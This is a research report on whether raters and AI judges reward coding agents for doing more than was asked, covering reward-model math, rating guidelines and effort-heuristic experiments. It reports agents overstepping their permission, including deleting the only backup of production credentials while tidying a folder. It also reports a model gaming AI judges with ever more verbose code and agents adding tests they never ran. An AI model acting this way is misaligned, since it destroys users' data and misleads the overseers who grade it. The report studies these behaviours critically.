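# Do Human Raters and AI Judges Prefer AI Agents That Do More Than Was Asked?

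## What is compared, and how a preference becomes a training signal

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks through steps such as editing files, running commands or using websites. Developers train and rank them partly on comparisons, in which a person or another language model looks at two pieces of work for the same request and picks the better one. Enough of these picks, turned into a score, can influence what the next version of an agent does, so agents can learn to do what judges prefer. This report examines whether judges prefer work that is longer, fuller or more enterprising than the request called for. Such a preference matters most when judges reward extra work they have not checked.

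Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that `parse_date("05/11/2026")` returns 11 May when it should return 5 November, and asks for a fix. Patch A changes one line to swap day and month in the format string. Patch B makes the same change and adds input validation, so the function now raises an error on an empty string instead of returning `None`. It also adds four tests and a README page on date formats, renames a helper function, and updates the three files that call it. With either patch, the function returns the right date.

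Real cases can go further than this invented one. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave several models a Python function with a one-line bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation, type conversion and resampling. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

### Five things a judge might be rewarding

A judge who picks patch B may simply be responding to its length in lines or words. A patch can be long without going beyond the request, as it would be if an agent fixed the one bug by rewriting the whole parser in sixty lines.

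Thoroughness is completeness within the scope, which is what the request asks for or clearly implies, including what the agent has permission to touch. If a second function in the same module reads dates with the same wrong format, a thorough patch fixes both. If the two functions share a constant, the patch may need only one line. Patch A could therefore be thorough while patch B, though larger, misses the second function.

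Coverage is a looser measure that counts how many relevant points an output addresses, correctly or not, so patch B covers testing even if all four of its tests assert the wrong date. An unrequested addition is anything outside the scope, useful or not. The README page and the rename qualify, and so do the tests unless the project expects a test with every fix. Initiative means acting or offering help without being asked. An agent that submits patch A, mentions that the export module has the same bug, and asks whether to fix that too has shown initiative without changing any other files.

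### When the larger patch is better, and when it is worse

The tests are the best thing in patch B. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had patched. The tests those agents had added caught 68% of the bugs, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%. But *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when one agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence, and the user has to check them as well. An agent that had misread the date order would write tests confirming the misreading. Among the test-writing patches that Goel and colleagues could trace step by step, only 8.7% had a recorded run in which a test failed before the fix and passed after it.

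More work is also better when the request implies more than it states. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case from a library that reads cron schedules, the timetables of Unix systems. The task was to make the code run under Python 3. The project's developer defined replacements for the outdated names once for the whole module, while an agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed their tests. Later code from the project's history relied on the module-wide definitions, and when the agent worked on a new task on top of its own narrower fix, 8 of 10 tests failed for reasons unrelated to that task. The comparison favors the developer, since the later code was built on the developer's version. Still, a user who asks for Python 3 support presumably wants it for the whole module.

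But a reviewer must work out what patch B changed and whether it is safe, and the rename alone spreads that work over several files. The validation is riskier, because any code that relied on getting `None` for an empty string now crashes. When Goel and colleagues removed, one at a time, blocks of agent-written code that the task's tests did not require, the program's behavior changed in 89% of cases. This does not prove that the code was unwelcome, because in about a third of all cases the human developer's own fix behaved the same way as the agent's full patch.

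Extra work sometimes makes an agent fail the original task. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tests a setup in which a reviewer model and a critic model argue over a coding agent's work. In one example, the task was to add one argument to a table writer in the astronomy library Astropy. An agent without the reviewer and critic wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests, which the agent cannot see. When they were included, the reviewer raised a hypothetical case involving a separate read function. The agent then wrote code for that case, also removed an existing class variable, and failed the hidden tests with a 32-line patch. The failing patch was only eight lines longer, so the size of an addition is a poor guide to the harm it does.

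Some additions go beyond what the user authorized. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls agents "overeager" when they expand the scope of a harmless task on their own, and treats this as a problem of permission, separate from skill. In its opening example, four coding products were casually asked to tidy a folder that held junk, project files and an old backup of production credentials. Three deleted the backup, which was the only copy. They also removed the junk, so they had completed the task as stated.

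Working programmers complain both when a coding assistant does too little and when it does too much. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, Alibaba's model developers, analyzed how engineers at the company responded to a coding assistant. The team attributed 8.9% of the negative responses to omissions, 6.3% to actions beyond the instructions, and more than half to faulty execution. An AI judge assigned each complaint a single reason from a list that ranked omissions above actions beyond the instructions, so the 6.3% may be a little low.

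### From a choice to a score

Very little of this detail reaches the training data. A preference pair holds a request, two outputs and a label for the winner. Developers collect such labels because judging outputs is easier than producing them. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback that people can say which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labelers work under time pressure and may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

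The wording of the question also matters. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. In about 95% of the cases with a clear majority, the developers chose the repair with less excess editing. A rater asked only "which is better?" might well choose patch B.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often give the same job to an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or score outputs. They may also supply a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. For the date parser, a rubric might award five points for the right date, two for a test and one for documentation. Patch A would then earn five of the eight points and patch B all eight. If the rubric also deducted four points for changes to unrelated code, patch A would win five to four. Real rubrics are longer (the Qwen Team's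 checklists for web pages averaged about 26 items per task), but their scores also depend on which criteria are listed.

A reward model extends the labels to outputs that nobody has compared. Developers usually take a language model, attach a final layer that produces one number, and train it on preference pairs until winners tend to score higher than losers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects scores to choices:

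P(B beats A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two patches. Lambert derives the formula in *Lecture 2* of the same course by giving each item a positive strength and setting its chance of winning to its share of the pair's combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score produces the expression above. Equal scores give each patch a 50% chance of winning. If raters choose patch B in 70% of comparisons, the odds are 7 to 3, and the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. A 90% win rate implies a gap of about 2.2. Only the gap affects the win rate, so scores of 3.00 and 3.85 give the same result as −1.00 and −0.15.

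Training minimizes the average of −log P(winner beats loser). If 70 of 100 raters chose patch B, giving both patches equal scores produces an average penalty of 0.69. Scoring B 0.85 higher lowers it to 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or 0.61, and any other gap gives a higher average. This method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human preference pairs with this objective.

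The gap of 0.85 does not show why the raters chose as they did. The tests may have added 0.90, the validation 0.20 and the README 0.10, while the rename subtracted 0.35. Or the README may have added the full 0.85 and the other changes nothing. Both accounts fit the 70 votes equally well. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using. Finding out which of patch B's additions the raters voted for would require other pairs in which the additions appear separately.

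Disagreement among raters also matters less once developers start using the score. The 30 people who preferred patch A make the gap smaller, but an optimizer that maximizes the score will still select patch B every time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example from text answers of how small the gap can be. A reward model scored two responses to a question about why leaves change color. The long, heavily formatted response was wrong (it cited a nonexistent "autumn hormone") and scored −3.0312, while the short, correct one scored −3.0468. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the wrong answer only a 50.4% chance of winning, but a ranking by score still puts it first.

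Developers can train on the scores through rejection sampling, in which the model produces several outputs for each request and is trained on the highest-scoring ones. They can also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable and subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For an agent, the score may apply to the final patch or to the whole trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's steps and what it observed after each one. The term "reward model" can also refer to a model that predicts success, which need not involve people's preferences between patches. SWE-RM, which *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses as a baseline, predicts whether a finished run will resolve its task.

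### Four links, and other routes to the same behavior

The claim that preference training makes agents overdo things is a chain with four links:

1. Judges favor more work.
2. They cannot fully check the work they favor.
3. Reward models learn the preference.
4. Training on those rewards makes agents do more.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Raters may dislike the rename enough to choose patch A. If they choose patch B after running its tests and reading its validation code, their preference is informed, and an agent that picks it up has learned something useful. The first link is therefore worrying only when the second also holds. A reward model may never learn the preference, perhaps because its training pairs were chat answers, not patches. And a reward model that does score patch B higher may still change the agent little if the penalty for drifting is strong or another reward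 outweighs the score.

An agent that does too much also doesn't prove that the chain is at work, because many coding agents learn from tests. *CodeMidas* (2026), for instance, trains them on the results of automatically generated tests, with no reward model. Such a reward gives patches A and B full marks. It neither encourages nor discourages work on the README, but it rewards speculative validation whenever that happens to satisfy a hidden test. *SNARE* (2026), a study of overeager agents, points out that tests of task completion can even credit unauthorized side effects as part of a success.

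Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to repair code with a reward for correctness alone, and its repairs worked but changed more code than necessary. Adding a penalty for excess edits to the reward cut the excess by about three quarters. This stage of training didn't use anyone's preferences between patches. However, the starting model had already been through its makers' instruction training, so the experiment shows that over-editing can persist under a test-based reward, but not where it came from. Models may over-edit partly because they misread the request, since telling them to keep as much of the original code as possible also reduced over-editing.

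Separating these causes requires training runs that differ in little but the reward. The Qwen Team made such a comparison with web pages, but all the judges were AI, so it bears on human raters only by analogy. When the judges saw source code and fixed screenshots, the model learned to raise its scores by writing ever more verbose styling and script code. When a judge instead scored recordings of a program clicking through the page in a live browser, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher, as one would expect if the model writes more code because the judge can't check what the code does.

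## What rating guidelines tell people and AI judges to reward

Raters who choose patch B may be following instructions, since developers who collect preference pairs usually give their judges a written guide to what "better" means. Most published guides do not equate helpfulness with comprehensiveness, so instructions alone may not explain the choice. The four written for people all count padding or irrelevant content against an answer, and the one that comes closest to treating comprehensiveness as helpfulness is a prompt for an AI judge. All of the guides cover text answers, some containing code, rather than agents that edit files or run commands.

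### The guides compared

The two oldest sets of guidelines date from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and includes part of the instructions given to labelers. Anthropic published excerpts from its instructions to crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

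*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters to score each answer on several aspects, including instruction following and helpfulness. The paper includes the instruction-following prompt. A version of the helpfulness prompt appears in Argilla's *ultrafeedback*, a module in a software library for generating such data.

The chipmaker NVIDIA released its full guidelines with two datasets, *HelpSteer2* (2024), which excluded coding tasks, and the larger *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The newer dataset has 40,476 comparisons, including 8,857 about code, for which NVIDIA required raters with software engineering experience. Of these guides, only the 2025 one is recent enough to reveal much about current practice, and even its raters compared answers from models that were popular in August 2024.

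| Guide | Standard for a good answer | Does completeness raise the score? | Does padding or unrequested content lower it? | Is scope a separate criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, for people (Ouyang and colleagues) | "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task" | Not among the listed examples of helpfulness | Yes: "overly long or rambling answers" and invented context | No |
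| Early helpfulness data, for people (Anthropic) | "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help | No general rule, but one example ranks a fuller answer higher | Yes: "unnecessary chatter" | No |
| Instruction following, for GPT-4 (Cui and colleagues) | "Fully aligns, meets all requirements" | Yes, up to the requirements | No mention | Partly: the score covers the task's goal and restrictions |
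| Helpfulness, for an AI judge (Argilla) | "in-depth, offering profound insights and comprehensive information" | Yes, beyond the requirements | No mention | No |
| *HelpSteer2*, for people | "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for" | Yes, on its own scale | Partly: a checkbox for irrelevant information | No |
| HelpSteer3, for people (Wang, Zeng and colleagues) | "to the point without any unnecessary information" | Yes, on its own scale | Yes, and the shorter answer wins ties | No |

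### Complete or comprehensive

NVIDIA's raters grade whether a response covers everything the instruction requires. In the date parser example, they would give credit for fixing a second function with the same fault, but not for adding a README page.

The helpfulness scale in Argilla's library, by contrast, gives 3 out of 5 to a response that is accurate and meets the task's requirements. A response must be extensive to earn a 4 and comprehensive to earn a 5. Patch A, which does exactly what the programmer asked, would get a 3, while patch B could get a 5 because of its tests and README. A response with serious errors gets a 1 or 2 however much information it contains, so a judge that noticed a wrong test in patch B would have to mark the patch down. If the judge missed the error, it would have good reason to prefer patch B.

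GPT-4 may have worked from a somewhat different text. In a copy of the UltraFeedback data on Hugging Face, it justifies one helpfulness score of 5 by calling the answer clear, relevant, comprehensive and free of repetition. The wording of that entry also resembles Argilla's scale, so the original prompt probably combined the scale with a warning about repetition. Such a warning would make little difference for patch A, because an unrequested README may not repeat anything.

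In one example, the judge, GPT-4, also treated detail as part of following an instruction, although its prompt did not call for detail. Cui and colleagues show it scoring four answers for instruction following. The question was about the generally agreed best time to take vitamin D supplements. A two-sentence answer named a time of day but got a 3 because it lacked detail and left out factors that might affect the timing. A five-sentence answer, which GPT-4 had written, got a 4 for a similar reason. Two longer answers got a 5. Cui and colleagues present GPT-4's criticisms as accurate. They chose the example to illustrate the dataset.

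Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 write feedback on each answer and give it an overall score from 1 to 10. For this task, they told it not to introduce requirements that the instructions don't mention. This limits what GPT-4 may ask for, but doesn't tell it to penalize an answer for doing extra. They trained one reward model on the overall score and others on the average of the separate aspect scores, so the rules that shaped each model's training data depended on which score they used.

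### Padding, invented context and useful extras

Ouyang and colleagues told labelers that an output should not assume context beyond what the user supplied unless the task implies that it should, which is close to a test of scope. For example, a model asked for a polite reply to an email shouldn't invent the news that the user is free next weekend, but a model asked to write an email to Socrates can make up whatever it needs. They also told labelers to credit an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had phrased it badly. Labelers therefore had to judge what a request implies, as a reviewer does when deciding whether the second date function belongs in the fix.

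Anthropic told its crowdworkers that someone with a practical request wants a concise response, without irrelevant questions and comments. But one of its worked examples favors a fuller answer. A user asks an assistant without internet access what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. Anthropic called it a good response to say only that the assistant has no internet access, but preferred a response that also recommended a search engine and estimated the fare at a few hundred dollars. The user hadn't asked for a search tip, but it would help them find the price. In a later message to selected workers, Anthropic suggested asking for either a very concise or a very thorough answer and rewarding the model for complying.

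One example in the *HelpSteer2* guidelines, however, scores a shorter answer higher. The user asks for a "Yes or No" answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while an equally correct eight-word sentence gets 3. The longer answer also ignores the requested format, so brevity may not explain the whole difference. In another example, a list of 20 ways to prevent and treat eczema breaks off in the middle of a drug's name. It gets the maximum score for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness.

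The verbosity scale in both NVIDIA guides runs from answers that add nothing to what the user requested to answers with a lot of extra detail. It doesn't measure quality, since the top score applies whether the extra text is repetitive or insightful. The score therefore mixes length with unrequested additions, and a developer who wants to discourage either must decide how much it should count. To test its 70-billion-parameter reward model on a standard benchmark, HelpSteer2 combined the model's five predicted ratings using weights that included 0.65 for helpfulness and −0.4 for verbosity. With the other ratings equal, an answer one point more verbose scores 0.4 lower. If the extra text also raises its helpfulness rating by one point, the answer scores 0.25 higher overall. The penalty comes from a search for the weights that worked best, not from the raters' instructions.

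The HelpSteer3 guidelines favor restraint the most. Wang, Zeng and colleagues reserved the top helpfulness score for responses without unnecessary information and told raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. In most other cases, length was not supposed to affect the ranking directly, but irrelevant detail would lower the coherence score and missing information the completeness score.

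The same document also gives raters reasons to choose the longer response. They should generally prefer an answer when relevant additional explanations make it clearer, and when rating code, they should check that it has enough comments. A rater could follow all these rules and still mark patch A down for having no comments.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues also adapted the guidelines into a prompt for an AI judge. They asked the judge to consider whether a response has enough detail without being too verbose, and they kept the rule against unnecessary information. They left out the tie-breaking rule to choose the shorter of two equally helpful responses, though the judge must still rank one above the other. Since they trained the judge to predict human ratings, it might still learn the rule from the data.

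### What developers ask of agents

These guides are better suited to judging patch B's README than its rename. An irrelevant paragraph in a chat answer takes some of the reader's time, but a rename changes code that other files depend on. The HelpSteer3 guidelines have no criterion for what the model was allowed to change, so a rater using them would have to treat the rename as irrelevant information or a question of coding style.

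OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, addresses this more directly. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, control side effects, and stay within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent should fill in unstated details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. By that standard, an agent could choose the date parser's format string without asking, but it should be more careful about making the function raise an error where it used to return `None`.

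The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, already paired helpfulness with restraint, as the 2025 version does. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists its defaults, which include "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" and "Be thorough but efficient".

Programmers also write their own rules for the coding agents they use. Shi (2026), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, drew a taxonomy of desirable behavior from 91 sets of these rules. *Towards AI as a Collaborative Partner* describes a version checked in interviews with 15 experienced developers. Its four main expectations are that an agent keeps to the project's standards and procedures, writes sound and dependable code, is good at solving problems, and collaborates well with the programmer. Scope is not one of the four, though a ban on touching unrelated files could fall under standards or collaboration.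 Developers' own rules can also determine whether patch B's tests are unrequested, and a rater may never see those rules.

### From the guide to the vote

Guidelines don't show how raters apply them, and the published guidelines are sometimes not the ones used to collect the training data. The InstructGPT excerpt comes from the final evaluations, in which labelers put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. While collecting the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but that doesn't establish that they followed the instructions.

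Raters' working conditions can also make them less likely to follow the instructions. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to check factual claims and never to reward false ones. Yet in a typical week, 80–85% of the comparisons from its selected workers came from people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task. Anthropic says this encouraged quicker conversations. It also warned that human feedback no longer penalizes a model's errors properly once they become subtle enough.

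The HelpSteer3 raters left more evidence, because each had to justify every choice in a sentence or two. Words about length or detail appear in 31.2% of these justifications overall and in 38.0% of those about code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher figure for code to the instruction about comments. They counted both "concise" and "thorough", so the percentages measure how often raters mentioned length or detail, not whether they preferred more or less of it.

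Combining raters' votes can weaken a rule even when most raters follow it. HelpSteer3 collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and rounded their average to a whole number. Suppose three raters find two responses otherwise equal, and their instructions say to slightly prefer the shorter one. If all three do, the label favors the shorter response. If one slightly prefers the longer response instead, the average favors the shorter one by a third of a point, which rounds to zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues left pairs with a score of zero out of reward-model training, so the two votes that followed the rule would have no effect on the model.

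They also give an example of how a model's response changed after training on these judgments. The model was asked for a melody in the style of a folk tune, written in a text-based notation. Before training, it gave a tune followed by an explanation. After reinforcement learning with a HelpSteer3 reward model, it put an introduction and a primer on the notation before the tune. This fits poorly with the rule against unnecessary information, but the raters had also been told to value relevant explanations, and a single example cannot show which instruction had more influence.

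## Experiments on visible effort and perceived quality

A rater who can't easily judge the quality of a piece of work may go by how much effort seems to have gone into it, whatever the guidelines say about padding. Patch B in the date parser example looks like far more work than patch A. Psychologists usually test this shortcut by keeping a product the same and changing what people see or hear about the work behind it. Such experiments can show that apparent effort raises ratings, but not that people prefer larger products. Only one of the experiments below deliberately varied the size of the result, and it detected no preference for the larger one. The older studies used poems, paintings, websites and forecasts, and the newer ones mostly used text answers from chatbots. None of the studies tested agents that edit files or run commands.

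### The effort heuristic

In *The effort heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) asked people to rate a poem, telling some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In another experiment, participants compared two paintings by the same artist. Half were told that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they believed had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did.

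In a third experiment, participants saw pictures of medieval arms and armor and rated a piece that had supposedly taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours to make. They gave higher ratings when the stated time was longer, and the difference was larger when the picture had a low resolution. If the same holds for code, apparent effort should matter most to reviewers who can't inspect a patch properly.

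*"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first two experiments. The result for the paintings held up, but the one for the poem did not, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) exposed participants to the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent, and found that this readily changed the conclusions they drew from effort. A reviewer who believes that good programmers write short code might count patch B's size against it.

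Signs of effort may raise people's opinion of AI-generated work too. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 university students about creative work made by people and by AI. Cues such as videos of the process and records of the time spent improved the students' opinion of the AI-generated work as well. The sample was small, and the students judged authenticity as well as value. Authenticity matters less for a bug fix.

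### The labor illusion

People may also value a service more when they can watch it working for them. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built a mock travel website and asked 266 people to search it for the same trip. One group got results immediately, and the others waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of fares coming in. Everyone received the same flights and prices.

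People who had watched the search rated the service's value at 5.36 on average on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who had seen only the progress bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer. In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one and chose between them. When the slow site displayed its search, 62% chose it with a 30-second wait and 63% with a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% chose it with the 30-second wait and 23% with the 60-second wait.

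Buell and Norton tested whether the display worked simply by telling people how much searching the service did. They showed some participants a list of about 100 sites that the service was about to search, followed by a 30-second wait with a progress bar. These participants later estimated that it had searched 53 sites on average, while people who had watched the search estimated 28. Yet those who had watched valued the service more, at 5.13 against 4.49. A 30-second wait with neither the list nor the display scored 3.82, and instant results without the list scored 4.76. Much of the display's advantage over the plain wait therefore came from offsetting the drop in perceived value that waiting caused.

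Buell and Norton propose that people who perceive effort on their behalf feel grateful and therefore value the service more. Their data fit this explanation, but participants reported perceived effort, gratitude and value in the same questionnaire, so the data don't show which came first.

The experiment that comes closest to comparing a small deliverable with a large one had 116 participants. All waited 30 seconds while the service searched either 3 sites or 36. The small search returned 15 results and the large one 433, and both included the same best offer. Participants noticed that the larger search covered more sites, but without the display they valued the two services almost equally, at 4.44 for the small search and 4.47 for the large one. Averaged over both sizes, the display raised the rating from 4.46 to 4.89.

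This is only weak evidence that size doesn't matter. Among people who saw the display, the larger search scored 5.16 and the smaller one 4.65, and with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Extra flights also burden the user less than extra code does, because a traveler can ignore 418 further offers, while a programmer who merges patch B has to maintain the renamed function.

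Visible effort can also lower ratings. In the last experiment, 280 people used a mock dating site that presented a match with an attractive, average or unattractive photo. When the photo was attractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated its value at 4.06, compared with 3.34 for people who got the match instantly, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the photo was unattractive, watching lowered the rating from 3.24 to 2.47. People can judge a photo at a glance, but the harm done by patch B's validation is harder to see because it appears only when other code passes an empty string.

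Work may improve when customers can see it, so customers who give credit for visible work are sometimes right. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes field and laboratory experiments in food service by Buell, Kim and Tsay. Letting customers and staff see each other contributed to a 17.3% rise in customer-reported quality and cut service time by 13.2%.

### Slow forecasts from people and from algorithms

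People do not always give machines the same credit for effort as they give humans. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) reported seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. In one, 486 people imagined working in sales and read forecasts from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm, each described as arriving quickly or after a delay. Participants rated the forecasts' accuracy on a 7-point scale. The colleague's slow forecasts scored 4.85 and the quick ones 3.34. For the algorithm, slow forecasts scored 4.69 and quick ones 4.91.

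Participants thought slow forecasts had taken more effort whether they came from a person or an algorithm, but they didn't treat an algorithm's effort as a sign of accuracy. Efendić and colleagues attribute this to how hard people believe forecasting is for each. About 81% of participants who rated the task for a person considered it hard, while 79% of those who rated it for an algorithm considered it easy.

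The penalty for the slow algorithm was small here, about a fifth of a point, but in another study it grew as people rated more forecasts. In that study, 236 people rated an algorithm's forecasts for 12 football matches, and each person saw either only forecasts described as quick or only forecasts described as slow. The quick forecasts were rated 0.44 points higher on the first match and 0.78 points higher on the last.

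Efendić and colleagues also ran two studies in which they told participants how difficult each forecast was. When forecasts were difficult, participants judged slower ones more accurate, on average across people and algorithms. But speed made no significant difference for the algorithm's forecasts overall, and each study had only 100 participants. If the effect depends on difficulty, people may credit an agent for long work on a hard problem but not on a one-line date fix.

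### Waiting for a chatbot to start

An experiment with a language model found the opposite pattern from the forecasting studies. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people three short tasks and a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Some participants created things, such as a slogan, while others gave advice on matters such as a job offer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer, after which the text always appeared at the same speed.

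Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. Participants also rated answers as more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). This second result is less certain because Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings. If the ratings were independent and the delay had no effect, at least one would show a result this strong about 18% of the time. They found no effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding, trust or whether the answers met expectations. The delay also didn't detectably change how often people wrote new prompts or copied the answers.

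Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, which fits the effort heuristic. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem. The results may differ from those of the forecasting studies partly because people might consider writing or giving advice harder for a machine than producing a number. Tan's participants also actually waited, while those in the forecasting studies read about a delay.

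### The same answer, delivered in two ways

A much larger effect appeared on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send one prompt to two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used a cost-saving feature that the site introduced in March 2026. When a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly showed the visitor either a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or a stored answer from the same model. The developers wanted stored answers to appear gradually too, but the server cut the pauses short. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh one.

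Fast and slow answers usually differ in many other ways. Hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write, and models that reason before answering can be both slower and better. The draw removes these differences by randomly selecting, for a given model and prompt, which visitors see the answer all at once. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the two groups had used the site similarly before and visited at similar times. The stored answers were only 1.3% longer than the fresh ones.

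Among the 1,005 votes that picked a winner, appearing all at once lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. The statistical uncertainty range is roughly 17 to 34 points, so the effect is large even at the low end.

Chen and colleagues also compared 265 texts that had received such votes both when visitors watched them appear and when they arrived all at once. The same text won 57% of the time in the first case and 29% in the second. This comparison doesn't rest on the random draw in the same way, but it shows that differences in wording can't explain the result. The effect also doesn't depend entirely on the contrast with an answer still appearing beside it. When both answers came from storage, each received fewer thumbs-up than fresh answers did, although the penalty was smaller.

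Voters could also label their choices. When a text appeared all at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect than when they watched the same text appear gradually. The labels were optional and submitted with the vote, so some voters may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Either way, a "complete" label is poor evidence that a rater checked what an answer covered. The same caution applies to the written reasons in HelpSteer3, many of which mention length or detail.

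Random assignment establishes that the manner of delivery changed the votes, but it can't separate perceived effort from easier reading. Visitors who watched an answer unfold saw what looked like work and could also read along. Those who got a full block of text may have skimmed it or taken it for a stock reply. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhou and colleagues that supports the reading explanation. Participants rated text quality highest at a pace slightly faster than average reading speed, which was also the most comfortable pace to read, though the effect on quality was small.

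Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to tell the two explanations apart. Researchers would show people the same answer over the same total time, either unfolding at a readable pace or appearing mostly in a final burst. They would tell half of the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. Knowing this should weaken the effect if people are inferring effort from the pace, but make no difference if the text is simply easier to follow.

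Once an answer had started to appear on the screen, taking longer to finish had no detectable effect on its chance of winning. Chen and colleagues examined 324,029 conversations in which both answers were fresh, using days when heavy traffic slowed some models more than others. They estimate that doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word.

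Doubling the wait made visitors less likely to ask a second question, by about 1.3 percentage points from a base of 23%. A vote between two slow answers can't measure this effect, because it applies to both answers. Likewise, a vote between two oversized patches would not measure the time needed to review them.

In the votes, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival was also 13.9 percentage points more likely to win than one the same length as its rival. But nobody assigned the lengths at random, so the longer answers may have won because they dealt with more of the question. The evidence on delivery is stronger than the evidence on length, but it comes from a narrow set of tasks. Ten prompts account for 62% of the answers eligible for the draw, and many prompts were short questions, such as one asking for the capital of France.

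### From visible work to larger deliverables

Patch B would benefit from the effort heuristic only if raters took its size as a sign of effort and gave the agent credit for that effort. The first step is plausible, but these experiments did not test it. Participants were told how long the work took or were shown different things while they waited, and a rater comparing two finished patches may have neither kind of information. The forecasting studies suggest that whether raters give credit for effort depends on the task. These experiments therefore make a preference for larger deliverables more plausible but do not demonstrate one.

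Agents could also earn credit by showing their work, since many display a plan, a log of their steps or a closing summary. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) uses the term "process transparency" for how an agent reveals its plans, actions, tool use and intermediate results. According to the paper, these displays are meant to help users understand what the agent did and check questionable steps. It warns that showing more can improve oversight but takes more of the user's attention. A direct test of the effort heuristic would give reviewers the same patch with either a long log or a short one, but published experiments of this kind are hard to find.

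The most closely related studies concern simpler systems. Tan and colleagues describe a finding by Lee and colleagues that users of image generators took longer waits to mean the AI was thinking harder, and sometimes rated identical images more highly. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing the message "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust. Chen and colleagues cite research on product recommendation software, which users rated more highly when they thought it had put in more effort.

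Unlike a pause or a progress message, an agent's log contains information a reviewer can use. A long log might make patch B look more careful, but it might also show that the agent never ran the four tests it added, which could lower a reviewer's opinion of the patch.

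## How much of an agent's work raters can check

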